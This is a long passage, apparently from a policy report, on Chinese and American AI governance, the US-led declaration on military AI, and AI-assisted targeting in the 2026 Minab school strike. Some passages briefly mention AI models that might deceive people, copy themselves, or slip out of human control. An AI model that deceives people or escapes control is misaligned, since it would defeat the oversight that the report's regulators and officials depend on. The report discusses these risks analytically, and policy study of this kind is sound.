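| AI Safety Governance Framework | First version 2024, third September 2026 | No | A wide range of risks, including loss of control |

Under the first of these rules, a company whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" must file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within ten working days of launch. The CAC is both a government regulator and an office of the Communist Party. The 2023 interim measures extended filing to chatbots and similar services, and also required a security assessment. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

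A technical document from February 2024 sets out the criteria for the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the political system. The others include discrimination, breaches of commercial ethics and violations of privacy. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and has people check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The company also prepares a set of questions the model should refuse and a set it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a chatbot that refuses every question would fail.

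The same document is much less specific about dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but it sets no number of test questions and no pass mark for these risks. Regulators could therefore use a precise test to reject a model for what it said about Tiananmen Square, but had mainly a general warning and whatever questions the company had included to judge whether a model gave dangerous help with nerve agents.

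Chinese officials take these dangers seriously in published guidance. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, covers the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The committee issued a third version a year later. Because the framework is only guidance, companies can disregard it without breaking the law.

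The binding rules also apply too late to control the most dangerous models. The interim measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any capability and use it internally without filing anything. This exemption makes sense for harmful content, since text that nobody reads does no harm, but a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous as soon as someone can run it.

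Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has pointed out that Chinese regulators can reuse tools they build for one purpose. The CAC designed its registry of algorithms for recommendation feeds, then applied it to chatbots. It could add questions about weapons or cyberattacks to a procedure that every large company already knows. On this view, China could probably impose binding limits on dangerous capabilities faster than the United States could, because it already has the officials and forms it needs and routinely approves models before release.

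The rules have constrained the industry. Baidu, the search company, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the approval system had come into operation. For five months, China held back its best-known answer to ChatGPT while American companies signed up users, even though it was trying to catch up in this technology. The rules mainly protected the Party's control of information, which was a priority long before AI became a concern.

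The government also relaxed its demands when it thought their drawbacks were too great. Its April 2023 draft rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the government asked in the final version for "effective measures" to improve accuracy, and dropped a schedule of fines. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025.

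### The policies that speed AI up

MIRI dates China's willingness to cooperate on AI to at least 2017, citing that year's national AI development plan. The plan promised laws, ethical norms and international cooperation, but its primary goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Xinhua valued that industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion dollars) in 2025. If the two figures cover the same companies, China reached the 1 trillion yuan target five years early.

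In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, a programme to spread the use of AI through the rest of the economy. Its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users in key sectors by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The sectors include factories, scientific research, health care and local government. In guidelines issued in October 2026, the Party leadership and the State Council ordered both faster adoption and closer monitoring of risks.

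AI Plus is an acceleration policy, but it isn't obviously an attempt to race the United States. China has an ageing workforce and slowing growth, and would want more productive factories even without American competition. Its chip policy is more clearly racing. Washington began to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in 2024 Beijing set up the third and largest phase of its state semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan. China is trying to produce at home, as fast as it can, the chips that the United States is trying to deny it. The export controls have made this effort more urgent, so American policy is responsible for some of the racing that American officials criticize.

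When Xi led a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, in April 2025, he called for self-reliance and for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software. He also called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. He used almost the same words about safety before foreign guests in Shanghai fifteen months later. This consistency is some evidence that Chinese leaders mean what they say about safety, since one would expect organized hypocrisy to involve telling the two audiences different things about risk. It doesn't show how they would choose if a safety measure threatened to slow the development of better chips.

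China's race to develop AI is clearest in its armed forces. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentized" forms, in which AI supports weapons and command, and admitted that the Chinese military still lagged far behind the world's leading forces. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Georgetown's CSET, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 publicly recorded military purchases from 2020 and estimated that the military was spending over 1.6 billion dollars a year on AI. A later CSET study counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, many of them to universities and private companies. The totals aren't comparable because the two studies collected different records, and neither includes secret purchases.

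The calls for prudence in the 2021 position paper and the 2023 Initiative apply to these purchases, while the domestic rules on algorithms, chatbots and labels were not written for them. Two understandings between leaders also apply. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and two years later he reached the broader understanding with Trump that Bessent described. China also declined to sign the declaration at the 2026 summit on military AI.

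### How observers read the gap

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank that follows the Chinese military closely, regards Beijing's talk of responsible AI as self-serving, and much of it plainly is. China can't buy the best chips, so it has an obvious interest in a principle against technological monopolies. It also wants customers and allies in Africa and Asia, and offering them training helps it win them. But a self-interested policy can also be sincere. China's promise not to devalue the renminbi was in its own interest too, and its neighbours still benefited.

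MIRI reads the same record more hopefully. Its memo quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would become a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that everyone ignores. It also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, who said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Both men spoke for their government, and their language on loss of control was stronger than that of American officials in 2026.

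MIRI's memo collects only encouraging statements, as its title indicates, so it doesn't show how often Chinese officials say the opposite. MIRI also has an interest in finding China willing, since its proposal to halt superhuman AI has little chance otherwise. A country that is behind loses less from a general slowdown than the leader does, so it gives up little by calling for restraint, whether or not it is sincere. The same call would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if Chinese officials kept making it after their companies had taken the lead.

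Some of the people in MIRI's memo are scientists, whose fears are harder to explain as tactics. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and he has told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. Both help lead CnAISDA, a network of research institutes that China presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. So does Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who has long advised the government on AI. All three have access to the people who decide, which Schimmelfennig's account of enlargement suggests critics need, but they have no power to stop a release, even through CnAISDA.

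Many Chinese scholars would deny that there is a gap to explain. Official doctrine since the 2010s has been to plan for "development and security" together, and a common saying in Chinese debates is that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. A country that depends on foreign chips and models can't enforce its own rules on them, so from this point of view self-reliance comes first and makes regulation possible. *Economic Daily* adds, correctly, that governance is fragmented and that developing countries have too little say in it. The argument is coherent, but if speed is always a form of safety, no amount of acceleration could count as irresponsible, and the American argument for staying ahead has the same weakness.

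### What the claim costs China

Most of what China has promised abroad fails the first of the five questions, because it forbids nothing that China wants to do. For example, China's leaders are not known to want an AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own. The domestic rules do forbid things that companies want, as Baidu's five-month wait shows. But the Party chose those limits to protect its own authority, and would have imposed them even if it didn't care about looking responsible abroad. The rules are strong evidence that China can restrain its AI companies, but only weak evidence that it would do so for the sake of other countries.

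Companies also face closer checks than the state does. The CAC examines what companies release, and a company that cheats risks losing its service. No independent court, newspaper or legislature in China can demand records of the government's own conduct, least of all the military's. Outsiders depend on procurement notices, which the military can stop publishing. In the signalling model, *p* and *k* are both substantial for Baidu and close to zero for the People's Liberation Army.

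Other WAICO members could in principle impose the missing penalty by quoting Xi's words back to China, as the applicants for EU membership did with Western leaders. But they signed for different reasons. Kazakhstan's government said it wanted to share in good practice and narrow the technological gap. If Beijing kept its best models to itself or charged too much for them, such members would have good grounds to complain, and Beijing would find it embarrassing to refuse countries whose approval it has sought. If it trained a dangerous model in secret, they would probably never know. Concern for its image as a responsible country may well therefore make China keep its promise of access. That would make AI more widely available, which is nearly the opposite of the caution Xi called for in Shanghai.

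China's promises should last longer than American ones, at least on the surface. China has no election that could bring in a president who rejects the language of responsibility, as happened in the United States between the Seoul and Paris summits. A ratified treaty with a headquarters is also harder to abandon than a promise made in a speech. China's binding rules are less secure than they look, because the regulators who wrote them can soften them without a public vote, as they did in 2023.

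It is hard to judge whether China would have acted the same way anyway, especially with the most advanced models, because a chip shortage already limits what its companies can train. A Chinese laboratory that doesn't build the largest possible model may be careful or may simply lack the hardware. Better chip supplies would make it easier to tell which. If the CAC blocked a finished model because of its capabilities, even though its political answers were fully acceptable, that would be the kind of evidence that no speech or ratification has provided.

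## The US-led declaration on military AI and what became of it

The United States has said much more than China about how its armed forces will restrain their use of AI. On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by late 2024. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told the summit that her country approached military AI with "responsible speed". She meant that armed forces should pursue the benefits of AI while keeping its use safe and lawful. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the *American Journal of International Law*, records the phrase. The Declaration's wording determines whether it could ever make a government go slower.

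### Ten measures

The final text dates from November 2023, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces it in full. Under its ten measures, states should:

- have their armed forces adopt and implement the principles
- take steps, such as legal reviews of weapons, to keep military AI within international law
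- have senior officials oversee systems whose use could have grave consequences
- minimize unintended bias
- make sure that staff take care when they develop and use AI
- let defence personnel audit how developers built a system
- train users to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily
- give every system explicit, well-defined uses
- test systems throughout their working lives
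- prepare for failures, for example by being able to switch a system off

All ten measures in the declaration begin with "States should". The word "must" appears only where the text refers to international law that already applies. In a closing list, the endorsing states promise that they "will" implement the measures, publicize their commitment and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" also appears in six of the measures.

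In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) defend this wording paragraph by paragraph. Shawn Steene worked on the text at the Pentagon, and Chris Jenks advised the US Army on the law of war. They point out that the Declaration covers payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons, so a single standard of testing would make no sense. The word "appropriate" lets an army test a missile more rigorously than a payroll program. The drafters wrote "unintended" bias because an army may deliberately favour language skills when it promotes officers.

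These are reasonable choices, but they leave each government to judge its own compliance. If a state fields a swarm of armed drones after two weeks of tests, a critic who calls this a breach has to show that two weeks was inappropriate, and the state holds the test results. Steene and Jenks add that the measure on audits doesn't entitle anyone outside a country's own defence establishment to inspect anything. The Declaration creates no inspectors and no penalties. On the day of its launch, Michael Klare objected in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that a state could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity".

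The measures also added little to existing US policy, though a state without similar procedures would have had more to change. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. They cite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as an example of senior oversight. With some exceptions, it requires senior officials to review such weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

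### What the drafters took out

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve measures in the February version. The drafters later moved the measure on continuing discussions to the closing commitments, deleted the one on nuclear weapons, and reworded most of the rest.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans should control all actions critical to decisions about using them | No clause |
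| Staff who develop and use AI | Appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Audits | Methods and data should be auditable | Auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
| Switching systems off | States should build in the ability | An example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports of military AI | Future discussions should consider them | No clause |
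| Overreliance on machines | No clause | Training should reduce the risk |
| Protecting civilians | Covered only through existing law | States should consider using AI to protect them better |

The last two changes are improvements, but most of the others made the text easier to sign. The nuclear clause was the closest the Declaration came to a red line, and the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* had treated it as a main proposal at the launch.

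The clause's removal doesn't show that Washington had changed its mind. The United States, Britain and France had made the same pledge, in almost the same words, in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) recounts. Keeping the clause would have placed no burden on states without nuclear weapons, and it would have committed any nuclear power that joined later. Perhaps the drafters still thought that it didn't belong in a text for states that mostly have no such weapons.

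### The endorsing states and the case for endorsing

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists 45 endorsing states besides the United States. They include every European Union member except Poland, as well as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Turkey. China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list. Some of the endorsing states, such as Iceland, which has no army, had very little to restrain.

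Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* cites analysts who said Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. This explanation is not very convincing, because the declaration barely limits any country's military options. China may simply not have wanted to endorse American rules.

Supporters of the Declaration thought it could help because most armed forces want weapons that work, and many lack the knowledge to test AI properly. They didn't expect it to stop a government that meant to cheat. Without a treaty, a ministry that has never reviewed an AI weapon for legality can copy the procedure of one that has and borrow training material on why operators defer to machines. Steene and Jenks called the text "only a first step". When the endorsing states first met, in March 2024, 161 people from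 60 countries attended and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal were to share the chairs with the United States.

Progress toward a binding treaty, the alternative to the Declaration, was also slow. States had been discussing autonomous weapons in an expert group in Geneva since 2017, and a clear majority wanted a treaty. But the group works by consensus, and several military powers, including the United States, opposed one. An official at Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called the Declaration an attempt to "radically undermine" the negotiations. Supporters could reply that the treaty was blocked anyway, but that argument is weaker when the United States makes it, because it was helping to block the treaty.

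The best evidence for the supporters' case would be a country that began reviewing AI weapons because it had joined the Declaration. The promise to release information on implementation could have produced such evidence, but the work seems to have lapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes training and advising other states as "previously done" under the Declaration, and suggests that the military AI summits take over this work.

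### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

The government that wrote the Declaration left office in January 2025. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy intended to make the armed forces "AI-first". He kept the term "responsible AI" but announced that hard-nosed realism would replace utopian idealism. Under the strategy, a responsible model was one without "ideological tuning" and without a supplier's restrictions on lawful military use. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. He also set up a board that could waive non-statutory obstacles to adoption, including testing and certification rules.

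In the strategy, Hegseth made an unusually frank case for racing. He wrote that the Pentagon had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here means how reliably an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

None of this required the United States to leave the Declaration or Hegseth to renounce its promise, though its drafters would probably have opposed the policy. The text never specified how much testing a weapon needs, so a board that waives a testing rule can always call the remaining tests appropriate, and other endorsing states could not easily prove a contradiction.

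President Trump extended the new approach to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he promised to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI. He also required agencies to test their AI systems and make sure they could monitor and correct them, and he held commanders accountable for lawful use. Michael Horowitz, who worked on these questions at the Pentagon under President Biden, saw considerable continuity with the earlier rules on who is responsible, but had doubts about how the administration would carry them out.

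Trump also rescinded Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 "and associated guidance". The guidance had prohibited several uses of AI, including removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A classified annex to the new memorandum may contain a similar ban, but outsiders can't check. Congress had put a related but less specific policy in the defence act for 2025, which calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. That policy remained in force because a president can't cancel an act of Congress by memorandum.

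### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had supplied AI to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", using powers that Congress had intended mainly for foreign or hostile suppliers. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that a federal court issued an injunction against the designation.

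Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude. If so, keeping the restrictions would have barely constrained it in practice. Its refusal suggests that it wanted to keep the option open or objected to a company holding any veto.

The objection to a veto has some force, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and soldiers would be in danger if a supplier disabled their software during an operation. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to use contract terms or other means to prevent companies from doing so. But Anthropic's terms, unlike anything in the Declaration, allowed someone outside the government to refuse to go along with a breach. An "any lawful use" clause leaves that role to courts and Congress, and American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons.

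OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. The contract language it published barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The part of the restriction based on department policy depends on the current version of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change.

The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. However, according to the Fudan analysis, the National Security Agency kept using one of Anthropic's models, which was good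 at finding weaknesses in software.

### Does the directive on autonomous weapons still stand?

Directive 3000.09 has never banned autonomous weapons. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon can meet this standard without a person approving every shot. The directive's main constraint is the senior review, which gives officials two chances to stop a project.

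Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what protection would remain if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. No revised directive seems to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version probably still applies. An update might also clarify the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July article on the legal site Just Security, argued for revising the definitions without replacing them.

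In October 2026, the GAO, Congress's auditor, provided better evidence of what had become of responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The GAO asked about six tenets from a 2021 memo, a precursor to the Declaration. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to apply them. But four said their projects' requirements didn't align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

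The office that teaches the rest of the Pentagon about these tenets was allowed to employ ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill more. This resembles what Frimpong found in AI companies, where ethics offices survive but lose their influence. The survey can't show whether or when a decline began, because the GAO had no earlier survey to compare and some of the projects were at an early stage. The sample of ten projects is also small. Still, an independent auditor examined a military AI programme and published its findings. The Declaration never called for such audits, and China's armed forces do not allow them.

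### The United Nations and the military AI summits

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The United States voted for it. Russia voted against it, having long argued that the subject belonged with the expert group in Geneva.

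A year later the United States voted against the follow-up resolution. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council that his government's general policy was to reject any attempt by international bodies to put AI under central control or global governance. That position is consistent, but it doesn't fit the resolution very well, since discussing military AI at the UN gives the UN no control over it.

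In the same session, the United States, Russia, France, Britain and Israel opposed a resolution calling for human control over the command of nuclear weapons, which more than 110 states supported. The American, British and French votes are hard to explain as opposition to the principle, because the three had pledged exactly this in 2022. But they had made that pledge on their own terms. A UN resolution would have given states without nuclear weapons a text to hold them to, much as those states already use the disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear powers can therefore sincerely support human control and still oppose a resolution that would let other states hold them to account for it.

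The military AI summits, which began in The Hague as a Dutch and South Korean project, lost support more visibly:

| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | 57 governments | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of 85 | No | No |

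The text at A Coruña, in Spain, included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and rigorous testing. It also included a promise to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Reuters' account in ThePrint. A government could have signed this without changing any of its programmes, yet 50 of those attending did not. Part of the reason was tension between Washington and its European allies, which delegates said made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

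The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that rapid progress made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use. He compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each fears limiting itself while its adversaries do not. This explains why a state might refuse a binding limit, but not why it would refuse a text without any, which the United States had willingly promoted three years earlier. The change of US government better explains that refusal.

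### Promises between leaders

The United States and China have moved closer to agreement in private meetings than in any of these public texts. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The statement went no further than existing American policy, and neither side offered a way to verify it. But China had not made this promise jointly with the United States before, and each government could now quote the other's words.

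In November 2026, Bessent described a limit on autonomous AI in "major military actions." Such a limit would apply well beyond nuclear weapons, but neither government has published a text that contains it. Xi's public remark about human control is consistent with the limit but does not confirm it.

The understanding's reach depends on what counts as "major". On 30 September, weeks before it was reached, Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's organizers want it working by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, they expect Hegseth to delegate whatever powers he already has. If "major" covers only starting a war or ordering a large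 attack, the understanding would allow drones that choose their own targets in battle, and the command could carry on as planned. If it also covers those drones, Trump has promised to restrain weapons that his defence secretary is hurrying to build.

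## AI targeting in war by states that endorsed responsible-use norms

Most of the AI that armies use in war sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and a person then approves the strike. An understanding that humans should make the major decisions would therefore leave most of this AI unrestricted. The United States used a decision-support system of this kind, the Maven Smart System, to plan its 2026 air campaign against Iran. On the first morning of the war, 28 February, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

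No source shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. The reporting points to a wrong database entry that passed through both software and several human reviews.

### From a database to an approved strike

The process that soldiers call the kill chain starts with records of places and people that an army might attack. Analysts compile these from satellite photographs, intercepted calls, informants and older files. Before an operation, officers turn the records into a list of proposed targets, which specialists review. In the American military, according to The New Indian Express, the reviewers include intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and the targeteers who match weapons to targets. A commander then approves or rejects each target.

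Maven can help with almost every step of targeting, including suggesting targets, ranking them and recommending munitions. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognize objects in drone video, and Palantir, an American data company, builds the current version. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging on one screen, which condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

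Maven also included Claude, the Anthropic model at the centre of that winter's contract dispute. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarizing documents, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A bad summary can mislead a reviewer about one target, but a system that suggests targets also influences which places people consider attacking.

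The US-led declaration on military AI covers software like Maven, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not, because a human still decides whether to fire. A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026).

### How the school became a target

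The Pentagon had not published its investigation by the autumn, so outsiders know its findings from anonymous officials. Bloomberg obtained the fullest account. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* retells it, but the headline puts more blame on AI than the facts support. The Decoder summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* article with similar findings, but that article and Bloomberg's account may not be independent, since it was Bloomberg that asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for comment.

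The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The main American targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system not linked to that database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, according to *The Decoder*, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The *New York Times* reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because an image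 from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The image may have been poor, or the officials may not have been looking for signs of a school.

The order to prepare an overwhelming first attack left little time to find such mistakes. Talks with Iran had collapsed shortly beforehand, and officers had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

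CNN's sources said that the software staff used to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If that is right, the commanders knew that some of their information was out of date, even if nobody told them that this building was a school.

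Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the team had shrunk from ten people to one. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would have taken ten people 100 hours each, but one person 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days. No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the Minab site, and no rule required a review by one.

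Reported death tolls vary. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, which some outlets interpreted as 168 children and 14 adults. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* that at least 175 people had died. In April the local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children.

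### Maven's part in the error

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some people at Central Command had relied too much on the system's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check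 for reasons to disqualify it.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while humans make the final decisions about what to attack and when. Nothing in the reporting on Minab contradicts him. But Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is too narrow to look only for an isolated AI mistake, because such systems can amplify existing failures. A wrong label in an old database does little harm until someone uses it to plan a strike, and Maven made it possible to plan a thousand strikes in days.

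### Practice compared with the declaration

The planning seems to have met the declaration's measure on senior oversight, because senior people were involved throughout. According to CNN, they were the ones who bypassed the alerts, so it is not clear that more oversight by the same commanders would have saved the school.

The declaration's measure on training, which warns against trusting a system too readily, fits the case much better. If officers thought Maven would catch stale intelligence, while its maker thought this was someone else's job, the officers had not learned one of the system's most important limits. The declaration also asks for explicit, well-defined uses, and Maven's use does not seem well defined if its maker and its users disagreed about it.

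It is harder to judge whether the Pentagon tested Maven properly. Air Force Times cites Defense Department data suggesting that the system identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. That rate is poor, but a higher one might not have helped in Minab, where analysts had labelled a fixed site years earlier. A more relevant test would give Maven's users a target list with some outdated entries and count how many they caught. The Pentagon has not published results of such a test.

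The drafters had removed the phrase "human judgment" from the final text, so the declaration contained no such promise for the United States to break. People did review the target, and their confidence in its military classification stayed high at every stage, but they all depended on the same record. If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error and they check independent evidence, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all trust the same wrong file, the chance stays close to 20%.

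### Human review under time pressure

People tend to defer to a machine even when their job is to correct it, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, they were more likely to miss it than students without the aid. They also followed wrong recommendations that their other instruments contradicted. Officers who expected Maven to flag old intelligence could have missed it in the same way when Maven didn't flag it, though the experiment tested students, not targeting officers.

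Lawfare cites the 1988 case in which the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Lawfare, the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the label. The Navy's own investigation put more of the blame on the crew, who under stress had misread accurate data. In both accounts, the crew had evidence that could have corrected the mistake but were too rushed or too confident to use it.

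Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets isn't the same as responding to an attack. The crew of the *Vincennes* believed they were under attack, while the planners of the Iran campaign were choosing fixed targets for a war that their own government was about to start.

Reviewers also need a way to check the system's recommendation. Hudson argues that someone who sees only a final recommendation and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress on 16 September.

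### The argument that AI could have saved the school

Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. The school appeared in satellite images, in Iranian business listings and on its own website. Software that compared old and new photographs, or searched the internet, might have found it. He wrote that reviewers normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for an automated comparison of images if something looks wrong. Nobody has established whether anyone did in this case.

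This argument is strong, though limited. Palantir's later additions suggest that such a check was technically feasible, and the declaration already encouraged states to consider using AI to protect civilians. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He has also warned against relying too heavily on machine outputs and cutting human review short.

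AI can reduce the error rate per strike and still increase the total number of errors if it allows more strikes. For example, if 1% of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong place, there are ten errors. If AI halves the error rate but allows 3,000 strikes, there are fifteen. These numbers are hypothetical, but the campaign against Iran was large. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Whether AI protects civilians depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to check targets or to attack more of them.

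### The inquiries after Minab

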